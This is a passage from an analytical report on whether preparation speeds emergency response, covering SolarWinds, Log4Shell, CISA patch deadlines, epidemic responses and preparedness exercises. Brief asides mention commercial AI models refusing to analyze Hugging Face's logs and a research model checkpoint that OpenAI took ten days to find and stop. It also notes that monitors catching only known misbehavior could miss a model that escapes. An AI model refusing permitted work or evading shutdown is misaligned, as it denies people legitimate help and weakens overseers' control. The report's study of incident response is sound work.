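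More evidence appeared on October 5, when software at the security company Palo Alto Networks blocked an attempt to run malicious code on the company's own Orion server. Anyone who had seen both cases would have had good reason to suspect Orion. The JCDC, which might have brought them together, did not exist until the following August. If someone had connected the cases at once, the government could have learned of the attack almost ten weeks sooner. A standing exchange between companies and agencies could have saved no more time than that from October 5, and even this assumes that both victims would have reported an event that each thought was isolated.

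Another private company, the security firm FireEye, made the discovery. An unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account helped FireEye find in November that intruders had broken into its own systems. It traced the break-in to Orion, told SolarWinds on December 12 and published its findings on Sunday, December 13.

CISA issued an emergency directive, *ED 21-01*, that same night. It required civilian agencies to disconnect or switch off the suspect versions of Orion immediately and to confirm by noon on Monday that they had done so. Agencies with the right skills had to copy the machines' memory first, to preserve evidence. The attack on customers had begun with the first tampered update about 260 days earlier, so the decision took up less than 1% of the time before the order.

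The White House activated the Unified Coordination Group on December 16, three days after CISA issued its order. CISA had separate power to issue the order, so it did not have to wait for the group. If the group had been required to meet first, the order might have taken days instead of hours.

In acting so quickly, CISA covered more versions of Orion than it needed to, and on December 18 it announced that only some of them contained the back door. Agencies with clean versions had therefore lost a network monitoring tool while searching for intruders. CISA's choice still looks right, since switching off Orion was the only known protection on Sunday night and CISA could narrow the order later.

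The directive also couldn't stop the attack for customers outside the government, but Microsoft and other companies did so by taking over the web address that sent the back door its instructions. Neither step removed intruders who had already moved deeper into a network or entered by another route. In January 2021 CISA was still telling agencies with signs of further intrusion to keep the affected machines disconnected.

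### What the auditors found

The coordination groups for SolarWinds and for a Chinese attack on Microsoft Exchange email servers both dissolved in April 2021, according to GAO. By January 2022, agencies had finished responding to the Exchange attack, but CISA and some affected agencies were still working on SolarWinds. Carolyn Maloney, who chaired the House oversight committee, called this troubling (House Oversight Committee Democrats, *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response*, 2022).

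Agencies told GAO that working with companies made their response more efficient and a central forum improved coordination. But they said sharing information with one another was often slow and difficult. The Exchange group involved companies more closely than earlier groups had, and the White House credited this with speeding up Microsoft's release of a tool that let customers protect a server with one click.

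Investigators also lacked evidence because some agencies had kept much poorer logs of network activity than others, and a coordination group could not recover logs that had never been saved. In May 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to improve their logging, but GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the August 2023 deadline for keeping the required logs.

These findings rest mainly on interviews and agencies' own after-action reviews. GAO's director for information technology told Federal News Network that the audit looked at the quality of coordination rather than technical forensics. The audit did not measure how much time the groups saved, and officials who took part in a group may tend to think it was worthwhile. The order of events on December 13, when CISA needed no new permission to act, is stronger evidence for preparation.

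### Log4Shell: a race that began with a leak

Log4j records what happens inside other programs. An attacker could use the Log4Shell flaw to take over a computer by getting a particular line of text into those records, in some cases by typing it into a chat window. The main account of the incident is the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), which reports the Cyber Safety Review Board's first investigation.

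An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported the flaw on November 24 to the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit whose volunteers maintain Log4j. The volunteers worked on a fix in public, as open-source projects usually do. Their proposed changes were visible from November 29, and they released a test version on December 6. On December 9 a Chinese security company, BoundaryX, posted about the flaw on the social network WeChat. The Board suspected that someone had identified the flaw from the test version but could not confirm this.

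Apache released the fix on December 10, earlier than planned. One technology company saw attackers step up their scanning for vulnerable machines within two hours of publication. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was counting 400 attempts a second to exploit the flaw.

No American agency could have made Apache's volunteers write the fix faster, and the Board does not report that any had learned of the flaw from Alibaba's private report. Once the flaw was public, CISA moved fast:

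- On December 10, it urged everyone to update and added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, which meant that civilian agencies had to fix it by a set date.
- On December 13, it opened a website with advice and a public list of affected products.
- On December 17, it issued an emergency directive that told agencies which systems to fix first and gave them two weeks.

The catalog entry is a good example of pre-authorization. CISA had issued the underlying order, directive 22-01, on November 3, so it could set a binding deadline by adding one item to the catalog, without drafting a new directive. The emergency directive came a week later and added detail, but agencies already had to act.

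### How much did the JCDC help?

The JCDC was four months old when Log4Shell was disclosed. CISA told the Board that JCDC members had sent it 17 threat analyses days before publishing them, along with some material they never published. CISA also opened Slack channels, which one company said were useful early on. Several people outside CISA described the JCDC as an important catalyst for sharing information.

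This is the clearest evidence that the JCDC saved time, but it concerns how quickly CISA understood the threat rather than how quickly systems were repaired. A few days' head start on analysis would speed up patching only if CISA passed on something that defenders were waiting for. The Board was also not fully independent, because it was part of DHS, as CISA was, and a DHS official chaired it.

Many defenders first heard of Log4Shell on Twitter, sometimes before any official source had published advice. Within days they had more advice than they could use. Researchers found further flaws in Log4j, and Apache released three more updates before the end of December, so teams that had just finished patching had to start again. CISA probably helped most at that point by providing one trusted source, so that defenders didn't have to compare dozens of others.

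In January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, warned in a blog post that it would pursue companies that failed to protect consumers' data from Log4Shell. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard anecdotal reports that the post led many companies to act. CISA has more expertise but cannot punish private companies, so its advice can have more effect when a regulator repeats it.

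### Finding every copy

Most organizations were slowed by having to find Log4j. Apache had no list of its users, and a company might have had Log4j inside a product inside another product without knowing it. The Board found that the organizations that responded best already knew what software they had and had trained staff to deal with such flaws. Nobody it spoke to had found vulnerable copies with a "software bill of materials", which lists a program's components and was supposed to solve this problem.

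Public figures show that organizations patched quickly at first but left some systems vulnerable for months. The cloud security company Wiz and the consultancy EY found that organizations had patched 45% of their vulnerable cloud resources by the tenth day. Tenable, which sells software that scans for flaws, reported that about 10% of the devices and programs it checked were vulnerable in December 2021 and 2.5% in October 2022. But 72% of organizations still had at least one vulnerable item in October, and an attacker may need only one. Some had reintroduced the flaw by installing old software on machines they had already fixed.

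The government had the same problem. In late December 2021, CISA said that all the large civilian agencies had patched or otherwise protected thousands of internet-connected systems. The following summer, it found that Iranian government hackers had broken into a civilian agency, probably in February, through a server still unpatched for Log4Shell. The emergency directive had required the agency to act about two months before the break-in, but someone still had to find the server and fix it.

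The response also took a lot of staff time. One cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on it, roughly a year's work for 16 people. Agencies and companies postponed important work, including fixes for other flaws, and the Board worried that exhausted staff would leave the profession.

It is hard to say how much harm this effort prevented. By July 2022 the Board knew of no significant Log4Shell attack on critical infrastructure, and attackers had used the flaw less than many experts expected. Fast patching may be the reason, or the experts may have overestimated the danger. Many victims may also have failed to notice or report attacks, and no central record of them existed. The Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer.

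### Do binding deadlines make agencies patch faster?

Patch deadlines are a better test than SolarWinds or Log4Shell, because they apply to thousands of flaws and some of the results are public. DHS and later CISA have tightened the deadlines several times.

| Directive | Issued | Deadline for civilian agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 15-01 | May 2015 | 30 days for critical flaws in systems that face the internet |
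| 19-02 | April 2019 | 15 days for critical flaws in those systems, 30 for other serious ones |
| 22-01 | November 2021 | Usually two weeks for newly discovered flaws that attackers are known to use |
| 26-04 | June 2026 | Three days for the most dangerous flaws |

Agencies fixed critical flaws much faster after the 2015 directive. Before it, they took several months on average, and by 2019 officials put the average at about three weeks. GAO found in 2020 that agencies had fixed 87% of critical flaws within 30 days by 2017.

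The deadline was one of several changes in 2015. DHS was also scanning agencies' systems and sending them regular lists of flaws, which would speed up patching even without a deadline. In June the government disclosed that hackers had stolen millions of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, and the White House ordered a 30-day "cybersecurity sprint" to fix critical flaws and other weaknesses. The improvement is too large to dismiss, but it is unknown how much of it came from the directive.

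The share of flaws that agencies fixed on time later fell again, and DHS officials blamed the 35-day government shutdown of 2018–19. The legal duty did not change during the shutdown, but fewer people were at work to carry it out.

Directive 22-01 requires agencies to fix the flaws listed in a CISA catalog, so the time taken to fix them can be compared with the time taken for other flaws. CISA reported in 2023 that agencies fixed catalog flaws an average of nine days sooner than others, and 36 days sooner on internet-facing systems. Bitsight, a company that rates organizations' security, found in 2024 that organizations of all kinds took a median of 174 days to fix catalog flaws and 621 days to fix others. Most of these organizations were private and had no duty to follow the directive.

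A simple comparison of listed and unlisted flaws overstates the deadline's effect. CISA lists a flaw because attackers are using it and a remedy exists, and both facts would lead a sensible company to hurry even without a deadline. Bitsight found that federal agencies were more likely than other organizations to meet CISA's dates, which suggests that the agencies' duty to meet them has some effect of its own. But agencies also get free scanning from CISA and may have better security staff than a typical small company.

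Organizations in general are slow to fix the flaws in the same catalog. In 2025 they completely fixed 26% of them, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a complete fix rose to 43 days, according to Verizon figures reported in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The median presumably leaves out flaws that weren't completely fixed, so it understates the delay.

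A fairer test would follow the same flaws in federal agencies and in similar private organizations, and compare how much each group sped up when CISA listed a flaw. Many companies follow the catalog voluntarily, so even this test would tend to underestimate the effect. On the existing evidence, a binding deadline probably makes agencies faster, but the strongest support is a before-and-after comparison that other changes in 2015 make hard to interpret. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, agencies had to report their progress under 22-01 but faced no punishment for missing a date, so any speedup came without a real penalty.

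### From two weeks to three days

The 15-day deadline in directive 19-02 is too long for the most dangerous flaws. In 2022, VMware released fixes for flaws in its software, and attackers studied the fixes and worked out how to exploit the flaws within 48 hours. An agency that patched on the fifteenth day would have met the deadline but been exposed for 13 days.

Directive 26-04 replaces both 19-02 and 22-01 (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). CISA now asks four questions about a flaw: whether the affected system faces the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and whether it would give them control of the system. If the answer to all four is yes, federal civilian agencies must fix the flaw within three days and check whether someone has already broken in. CISA (2026) said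 one reason for the change was that AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks.

The directive saves effort by letting agencies wait to fix less dangerous flaws. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day rule, while 60% could wait for the next routine upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to come up more often than that and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

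There are no results yet because agencies have until December 7, 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines. Cloud companies that serve the government must adopt matching rules by the same date, according to FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves them.

### A smaller system and a new emergency

Several parts of the system have shrunk or stalled since Log4Shell. In a review of its own first investigation, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2023) asked for a firmer structure, more authority and more resources. In January 2025, DHS dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese hackers who had broken into American phone companies.

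The Board reviewed incidents after the fact, so ending it did not directly slow any response, but it did make it harder to learn from incidents. President Biden had ordered the Board to review SolarWinds first, but it never did. The public learned only in 2023, from WIRED, that the Justice Department had seen signs of the attack in May 2020. An investigator with the power to demand evidence might have established much earlier why nobody followed up on those signs.

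CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. It can still issue a directive overnight, since that takes few people, but helping other agencies find affected machines takes many. In December 2024, CISA published a draft revision of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan that set out the main decisions officials would make during detection and response. A new administration took office before the public comment period ended.

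In October 2026, an emergency began much as Log4Shell had. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models to audit code found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web (2026) reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* that the fixes came out on October 21. Word of the flaws had already leaked, and many feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes.

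Some owners, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites without waiting for a fix, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Like CISA's order to switch off Orion, this gives defenders time when no repair is available, but users lose some of the service. An organization can decide in advance which parts of a site it could close for a day and who may do so. CISA's three-day deadline would have suited the next stage, installing the fixes, but it was not yet binding.

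SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that by October 26 attackers had broken into servers a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks. Five days is too short to conclude that the danger had passed, since the Iranian hackers probably used Log4Shell against the federal agency about two months after the fix came out.

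## Which preparations shortened the response to epidemics?

The best evidence is for money that a health agency could spend at once and a vaccine trial that researchers had kept ready. Both preparations were modest, and each can be compared with an earlier response that lacked it. Nigeria's containment of Ebola in 2014 and South Korea's testing in 2020 are more famous, but it is harder to tell how much of their speed came from preparation.

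| Preparation | Time without it | Time with it | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria's outbreak fund, 2019 | 6 days to start sending a team | 2 days | Before and after, 33 events |
| Uganda's stored vaccine trial, 2025 | Not started before the 2022 outbreak ended | 4 days | Before and after, one outbreak each |
| South Korea's emergency approval of tests, 2020 | 14 days to private testing in 2015, for a known virus | 15 days to an approved kit, for a new virus | Before and after, one outbreak each, hard to compare |
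| Nigeria's polio emergency center, 2014 | Unknown | In action 3 days after the first patient arrived | Anecdote |
| Britain's hospital research network, 2020 | Unknown | 9 days from draft protocol to first patient | Anecdote |

### Money that was ready to spend

In February 2019 the Nigeria Centre for Disease Control set up a revolving fund for investigating outbreaks, with a clear procedure for approving payments. *Impact of a Newly Established Revolving Outbreak Investigation Fund on Timeliness* (2022) compared 25 events from before the fund with eight from after it, and found that the median response time fell from six days to two. According to Resolve to Save Lives' *Fast flexible funds for outbreak response in Nigeria*, response time was measured from when officials verified a threat to when they began to deploy a response team.

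The other stages did not change, as one would expect if the fund itself caused the improvement. Notification still took a median of one day, and verification still took less than a day.

Eight events is a small number, though, and the dates given for the two groups overlap by several months, so the line between "before" and "after" is unclear. Resolve to Save Lives supported the fund and has an interest in its success. Even so, this is one of the few cases in which researchers timed the stage that a preparation was meant to shorten. The fund had cost little more than $300,000 by April 2020.

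### Polio staff who switched to Ebola

Nigeria had no such fund when a man with Ebola flew into Lagos, a city of 21 million people, on July 20, 2014. It did have an emergency operations center for polio, opened in October 2012. On July 23, the day doctors diagnosed Ebola, the government sent key staff from the polio center to Lagos to start a similar center there. The polio center's deputy manager took charge of the new center.

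The new center copied the polio center's way of working. One manager directed all the organizations involved, and daily meetings produced lists of tasks, each assigned to a named person with a deadline. Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues (2014), in *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak*, report that the government chose the manager for experience rather than rank. Contact tracers reported their findings by mobile phone, a method the polio program had used to track its vaccination teams. The tracers made about 18,500 visits to 894 contacts.

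Nigeria had 20 confirmed or probable cases, eight of them fatal. The last new case came on August 31, 42 days after the traveler landed. *The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola Virus* (Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues, 2016) gives the outbreak's length as 93 days, but this includes the 42 days WHO waits after the last patient leaves treatment before declaring an outbreak over.

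Staff still improvised much of the response, writing procedures where none existed, and slow funding threatened the expansion of the work. Few Nigerian health workers were willing to staff an isolation ward, because they had not been trained to treat Ebola safely. According to *Ebola in West Africa*, an account of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the treatment unit took 14 days to create. Staff also lost track of an infected contact who secretly flew to Port Harcourt on August 1 and started a second cluster. They did not look for his fellow passengers until more than 21 days after the flight.

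Nigeria was also lucky that the traveler was so ill that he went straight from the airport to a private hospital, where doctors suspected Ebola after malaria treatment failed. If he had gone to a relative's home, finding his contacts could have taken much longer. A laboratory in Lagos could test for the virus, and CDC experts arrived within 72 hours. Senegal and Mali, which also received infected travelers that year, stopped their outbreaks at one and eight cases, respectively.

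Shuaib et al. and Vaz et al. credit the polio structure with much of the success, but both groups include people from organizations that ran the response. The polio center almost certainly saved the days that officials would have spent choosing a leader and agreeing on who reported to whom. It is much less certain that Nigeria would have failed to contain the outbreak without the center.

### A vaccine trial in four days

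Uganda is a closer comparison because it faced the same virus twice. In September 2022 it declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, which is related to the best-known Ebola virus but has no licensed vaccine. Researchers wanted to test a vaccine by giving it to patients' contacts. The doses arrived about 80 days after the declaration, according to *Filovirus vaccines as a response paradigm for emerging infectious diseases*. The outbreak ended before anyone could receive one.

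Uganda declared another Sudan virus outbreak on January 30, 2025, and the trial enrolled its first participant on February 3. Muttamba, Bosa and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing an intra outbreak ring vaccination clinical trial for Sudan Ebola virus*, describe what the team had kept since 2022:

- a trial protocol that ethics boards and regulators had approved and that researchers had kept up to date;
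- vaccine doses in cold storage inside the country;
- field staff who knew the protocol, up to 100 of whom the team called up overnight;
- regular contact with the trial's sponsors, WHO and the health ministry.

The ethics board and regulators still had to clear the trial, which they did on the first day after the declaration. The team also had to give its staff refresher training and check with the manufacturer that the stored doses had stayed cold. The university institute that ran the trial got permission to pay the costs itself until the sponsors' money arrived.

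The comparison is strong evidence that preparation made the trial start sooner, although it covers only one outbreak before the preparations and one after, and everyone involved had more experience by 2025. The list shows which slow steps had disappeared. In 2022 the organizers had to choose among candidate vaccines, write a protocol and bring in the doses before they could start. The earlier start doesn't show whether the vaccine shortened the outbreak.

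The stored doses were useful because the same virus came back. When Bundibugyo, a related virus, reached Uganda in May 2026, there was no licensed vaccine and no equivalent trial ready to start with stored doses. Detailed preparations by AI developers are limited in the same way. A tested procedure for shutting down one model may save days if that model escapes but very little time if a different one does, whereas trained staff and a way to pay them are useful in both cases.

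### Dormant studies and the RECOVERY trial

Britain had tried a similar approach on a larger scale. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, its national health research funder paid researchers to design studies for the next one and then put them on hold. *The UK hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson et al., 2020) describes how the government activated these studies for COVID-19. One of them, designed in 2012, collected data on pregnant women admitted to hospital from March 1, 2020, a month after Britain confirmed its first cases.

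The researchers had the design, the funding agreement and many of the contacts in advance, but they had to rewrite documents about influenza to fit a new disease. Setting up a national study usually takes months, so the preparation probably saved a lot of time. But the evidence is anecdotal, and the amount of time saved is a guess because nobody ran the same study without this preparation.

The most useful British study, RECOVERY, was not in the portfolio. This trial of treatments for hospital patients went from a first draft of its protocol on March 10 to its first patient on March 19. On June 16 its leaders announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. The dormant studies may have helped indirectly. Wei Shen Lim, who led a dormant trial of dexamethasone for influenza, joined RECOVERY.

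RECOVERY's protocol was new, but the means of carrying it out already existed. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* attributes the trial's rapid growth to research networks and staff already in place throughout the National Health Service, and reports that 176 hospital trusts belonged to the network that ran it. The trial's simple design and the large number of patients also helped.

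The government improvised the rest during the pandemic. It created a fast approval route for urgent studies, and on March 16 it told publicly funded research staff to prioritize national COVID-19 studies. According to *Impacts of COVID-19 on clinical research in the UK*, the research network also stopped setting up studies that were not on the national list. Some of RECOVERY's speed therefore came from holding back research on other diseases.

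### Test approval in South Korea and the United States

South Korea learned from a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease. Its disease control agency did all the testing at first. As patients spread the virus inside hospitals, the government brought in 17 regional centers on May 30, commercial laboratories on June 3 and 40 hospitals on June 6. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* finds that testing capacity still fell short, which may have delayed diagnoses.

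After its MERS outbreak, South Korea created an emergency route that let regulators approve a test without the usual clinical studies. In January 2020 officials invited about 20 biotech companies to a meeting and promised fast approval. They had a first prototype a week later, according to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*. Authorized kits were available on February 4, 15 days after the country's first confirmed case.

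Measured from the first confirmed case, this was no faster than in 2015, when commercial laboratories joined after 14 days. But laboratories had known the MERS virus for three years by then, whereas Chinese scientists had published the genome of the new coronavirus less than four weeks before the first Korean kit was ready. Korea also expanded testing much further in 2020. According to *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management*, it could process more than 15,000 tests a day in February.

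The emergency route only allowed faster approval, so companies still had to design and make the kits. The agency expected the first kits to be imperfect, so it had more than 100 laboratories check one another's results. Increased funding may also help explain the fast response. *COVID-19 Responses of South Korea as Hybrids of Governance Modes* reports that the budget for infectious diseases and quarantine rose from about $59 million to $137 million in 2016, and that the state worked with companies to develop technology for early mass testing.

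An emergency approval route was not enough in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had held a similar power since 2004, and it authorized its first COVID-19 test, from the CDC, on February 4, 2020, the same day that Korea approved its first kit. But many state laboratories found that one component of the CDC test gave unreliable results, and most could not use the test for weeks.

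There was no quick replacement. Hospital laboratories could have used their own tests, but the emergency declaration required them to get the FDA's authorization first. The FDA relaxed this rule on February 29 and authorized the first test from a large commercial manufacturer on March 12, more than five weeks after Korea authorized its first kit.

The difference in speed between the two countries therefore arose after the first approval. Korea had recruited several suppliers, so one bad kit would not have stopped testing. The American system depended on a single kit, and its emergency rules made alternatives harder to use. The comparison is only anecdotal because the countries differ in many other ways, but the sequence of events in the American case is well documented and supports the view that a plan that depends on one tool should name a second. Hugging Face also learned that it needed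 a backup in July, when commercial AI models refused to analyze its logs.

### Seven days, one day, seven days

The 7-1-7 target, which public health researchers proposed in 2021, gives countries a common way to time their responses. Under it, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible authority within one day of detection, and complete the early response within seven days of notification. The early response consists of seven actions: starting an investigation, assessing the risk, confirming the cause in a laboratory, treating patients safely, taking protective measures in the community, informing the public, and setting up a body to coordinate the work.

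| Target met | Five countries, 2018–22 (41 events) | Thailand, 2024–25 (1,435 events) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection within 7 days | 54% | 85% |
| Notification within 1 day | 71% | 73% |
| Early response within 7 days | 49% | 83% |
| All three | 27% | 50% |

The figures for the five countries come from Bochner and colleagues, and those for Thailand from *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*. Thailand assessed every event that met its national criteria, whereas officials in the five countries picked events that represented their main risks and had enough data, so the figures do not show that Thailand performed twice as well. In both cases, officials largely judged their own work.

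In the five countries, officials took at least one of the seven actions within a day in 80% of events, but finishing all seven was much harder. Alarming diseases seem to get a quick response once somebody recognizes them. The early response took a median of three days for viral hemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, compared with 31 days for measles, polio and yellow fever. In Thailand, officials responded on time to 99% of dangerous communicable diseases but detected only 71% of them on time, a smaller share than for outbreaks in general.

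Bochner and colleagues also asked officials what had caused delays, and sorted the 129 answers by stage. The most common answer for detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease (12 of 41). For notification, it was that whoever found the outbreak did not report it (7 of 32). For the response, it was a lack of money or other resources to get started (9 of 56), followed by slow laboratory confirmation and shortages of supplies such as vaccines and protective equipment (7 each).

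Only one of the 129 answers cited inadequate plans or risk assessments as a problem. Officials may be reluctant to criticize their own plans, and a good plan could have prevented some of the other problems. But the answers fit the evidence from Nigeria and Uganda, where money, supplies and trained people shortened the response. They also give reason to doubt that a written plan alone will speed up the response to an AI incident.

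The newest figures, from *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026), cover 83 outbreaks in Africa in 2024. The median time was four days for detection, less than a day for notification and one day for starting a response. These results look better than the five-country results, but the study measured detection and response differently. It counted an outbreak as detected when the first patient reached a health facility, even if the staff there mistook the disease for something else. It measured response time only until the response began, not until all seven actions were complete.

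Laboratory testing, which Moussana and colleagues timed separately, was one of the slower parts of the response. Only 48% of results came back within a day of the sample's arrival at the laboratory.

Missing records are a problem in all such studies. *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies* found complete documentation for only 82 of 129 outbreaks in Uganda between 2018 and 2022. None of the 7-1-7 studies compares places with and without a particular preparation, so they are weak evidence about what would shorten a response, though they are good evidence about where delays occur.

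For AI, the targets would have to be much shorter, and in July OpenAI missed even the seven-day target for detection.

### Has the world become faster at noticing outbreaks?

Outbreak detection sped up around the turn of the century. A 2010 study by Chan and colleagues covered outbreaks that WHO reported between 1996 and 2009. The median outbreak was discovered after 23 days and made public after 32, and these delays shrank by about 7% and 6% a year, respectively.

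*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) added five more years of data, for a total of 347 outbreaks. Over the longer period, discovery improved by 5.5% a year and telling the public by 2.5%, so progress had slowed. However, an average of 2.5 outbreaks a year went undiscovered for more than 102 days before 2007, and none did afterwards.

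There is fairly good evidence that outbreaks came to be discovered faster, but the cause has not been established. The revised International Health Regulations, which require countries to maintain systems for detecting and reporting outbreaks, took effect in June 2007, and discovery was much faster after that date than before it. But when Kluberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with other years as the dividing line, the difference was largest for 2005, two years before the rules applied. Countries may have prepared early, or the improvement may have come from the spread of the internet and the shock of the 2003 SARS epidemic.

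Later figures from Africa are mixed. According to *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region*, between 2017 and 2019 outbreaks were detected faster and ended sooner, but notification became slower. Only 184 of the 296 outbreaks had usable detection times.

Earlier detection may also come too late to contain an outbreak. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, faster testing of samples from California might have brought the global alert forward by about a week, to April 18. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* concludes that the earlier alert would probably not have contained the virus, which had already spread through Mexico and the United States.

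### A ready test for the wrong virus

The Ebola epidemic of 2026 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how a tool prepared in advance can slow detection. In early May, people in the east of the country warned on social media of unexplained deaths. The provincial laboratory had a rapid Ebola test, and 20 samples came back negative. *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (Akande, Bright and colleagues, 2026) explains that the test, which was working as designed, detects only the Zaire species of the virus. The patients had Bundibugyo virus, which scientists had known about since 2007.

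The national laboratory in Kinshasa found the virus on May 14, and the government declared an outbreak the next day. Akem and Oben (2026), in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*, found that the laboratory result came 20 days after the first documented symptoms and six days after the official alert. The true delay was much longer. Bagalwa and Banchereau (2026), in *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*, report that genetic evidence later put the start of the outbreak in February and that doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid.

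A wrong negative result can be worse than no result, because it gives people a reason to stop looking. Akande and colleagues think the test may have made clinicians less suspicious of Ebola, though nobody has measured how many days of delay this caused. A monitor that checks AI agents only for known kinds of misbehavior could reassure staff in the same way.

Neighboring Uganda did far better. It confirmed an imported case on the day Congo declared the outbreak, activated its national task force the next day and ended its outbreak in August after 20 cases. By November 17, WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in the epidemic. Uganda's experience from 2022 and 2025 probably helped, but it also knew which virus to look for almost from the start and faced neither armed conflict nor three months of hidden spread.

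### When leaders waited

Officials sometimes delay even after they have been warned and have the power to act. WHO learned of the West African Ebola epidemic in late March 2014. It could declare an international emergency at any time, but did so only on August 8, after 961 deaths. Internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 showed senior officials worrying that a declaration would anger the affected countries or hurt their economies.

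In 2026 WHO used the same power two days after Congo declared its outbreak, without waiting for its emergency committee to meet. The rules allowed a quick decision in both years, so the difference came mostly from WHO's willingness to make one. WHO's declaration did not stop the epidemic, which had by then been spreading for about three months.

The United States and Britain, which had the highest preparedness scores in 2019, also hesitated over COVID-19. On February 25, 2020, Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, warned Americans to expect the virus to spread and seriously disrupt daily life. The White House issued national social distancing guidelines 20 days later, after President Trump had spent weeks playing down the danger.

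Britain locked down on March 23, 2020, under a public health law from 1984. The country's official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2025 that this was too late, and cited modeling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. Politicians were partly responsible for the delay, but scientific advisers had also underestimated how far the virus had spread, and the government was working from a plan for influenza.

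These cases are anecdotes, and the estimate of deaths depends on a model. But the dates are certain, and they show that standing authority does not speed up a decision if the leader who holds it is reluctant to use it. A response that starts by default could help, because a reluctant leader would then have to act to stop it. Few governments would accept an automatic lockdown because it is so disruptive, so defaults are better suited to less disruptive steps, such as OpenAI's pause of internal tests.

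## Do exercises make real responses faster?

Rehearsing a short, urgent procedure probably makes a team faster at it in a real emergency. The best evidence comes from maternity wards, where staff delivered babies several minutes sooner if they had practiced. There is much less evidence that large exercises involving many organizations speed anything up. Participants usually leave more confident, and organizers write down the problems they found, but in several well-known cases many of those problems remained when the real emergency came.

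### What an exercise can time

*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes exercises in which people discuss what they would do from those in which they actually do it.

| Type | What happens | What it can show about speed |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Staff talk through an emergency in a meeting, usually skipping over the waiting | Missing powers, unclear roles and disagreements that would delay a decision |
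| Drill | One organization practices one task | How long that task takes |
| Functional exercise | Staff in emergency centers exchange messages and make decisions in real time, while the emergency itself stays simulated | How long notification and decisions take |
| Full-scale exercise | Several organizations carry out the plan with real staff and equipment | How long the whole response takes, except for detection if staff know the date |

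OpenAI needed ten days in July to find and stop the last running checkpoint of its research model. A tabletop exercise would probably have missed that delay, because participants only have to say that they shut the model down, and everyone could have assumed that one order was enough.

More realistic exercises cost more, so organizations hold them less often. England's health service requires each hospital to hold a tabletop exercise every year, but a live exercise and a command post exercise (a kind of functional exercise) only every three years.

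### The national cyber exercises

The largest cyber exercises are mostly functional. In Cyber Storm, which CISA holds about every two years, roughly 2,000 people from agencies, companies and foreign governments take part from their own workplaces. They receive invented alerts, news reports and phone calls from the organizers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, uses a similar method in Cyber Europe, which simulated attacks on energy companies in 2024. GridEx, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation holds every two years, simulates combined cyber and physical attacks on the power grid and adds a tabletop exercise for executives.

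The public reviews of these three exercises mostly cover whether participants understood the plans, shared information and knew whom to call. They generally don't report how long each step took or whether repeat participants had become faster.

Locked Shields is more like a competition. Every year, a NATO-affiliated center in Estonia has national teams defend simulated networks against live attackers. Judges score the teams on how well they keep services running and report incidents, among other things. All the teams face the same attacks, so their scores can be compared fairly within a year. Comparing scores across years is harder because the attacks and team members change, and the published results mainly name the best teams.

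These exercises give little practice at detection, because the organizers supply the signs of an attack. When Cyber Storm took place in August 2020, the SolarWinds intruders were already inside federal networks.

### Manchester, two months after the rehearsal

Research on health emergency exercises offers much more evidence about confidence than about speed. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 86 studies. Straight after an exercise, participants knew the plans better and felt more competent, and organizations had found gaps in their procedures. Few of the studies followed participants into a real emergency, so the review could not establish whether the gains lasted or improved a response.

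*Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, reports that participants gave the exercises their lowest rating for identifying key gaps. Countries that had exercised together said this improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, but that was their own assessment.

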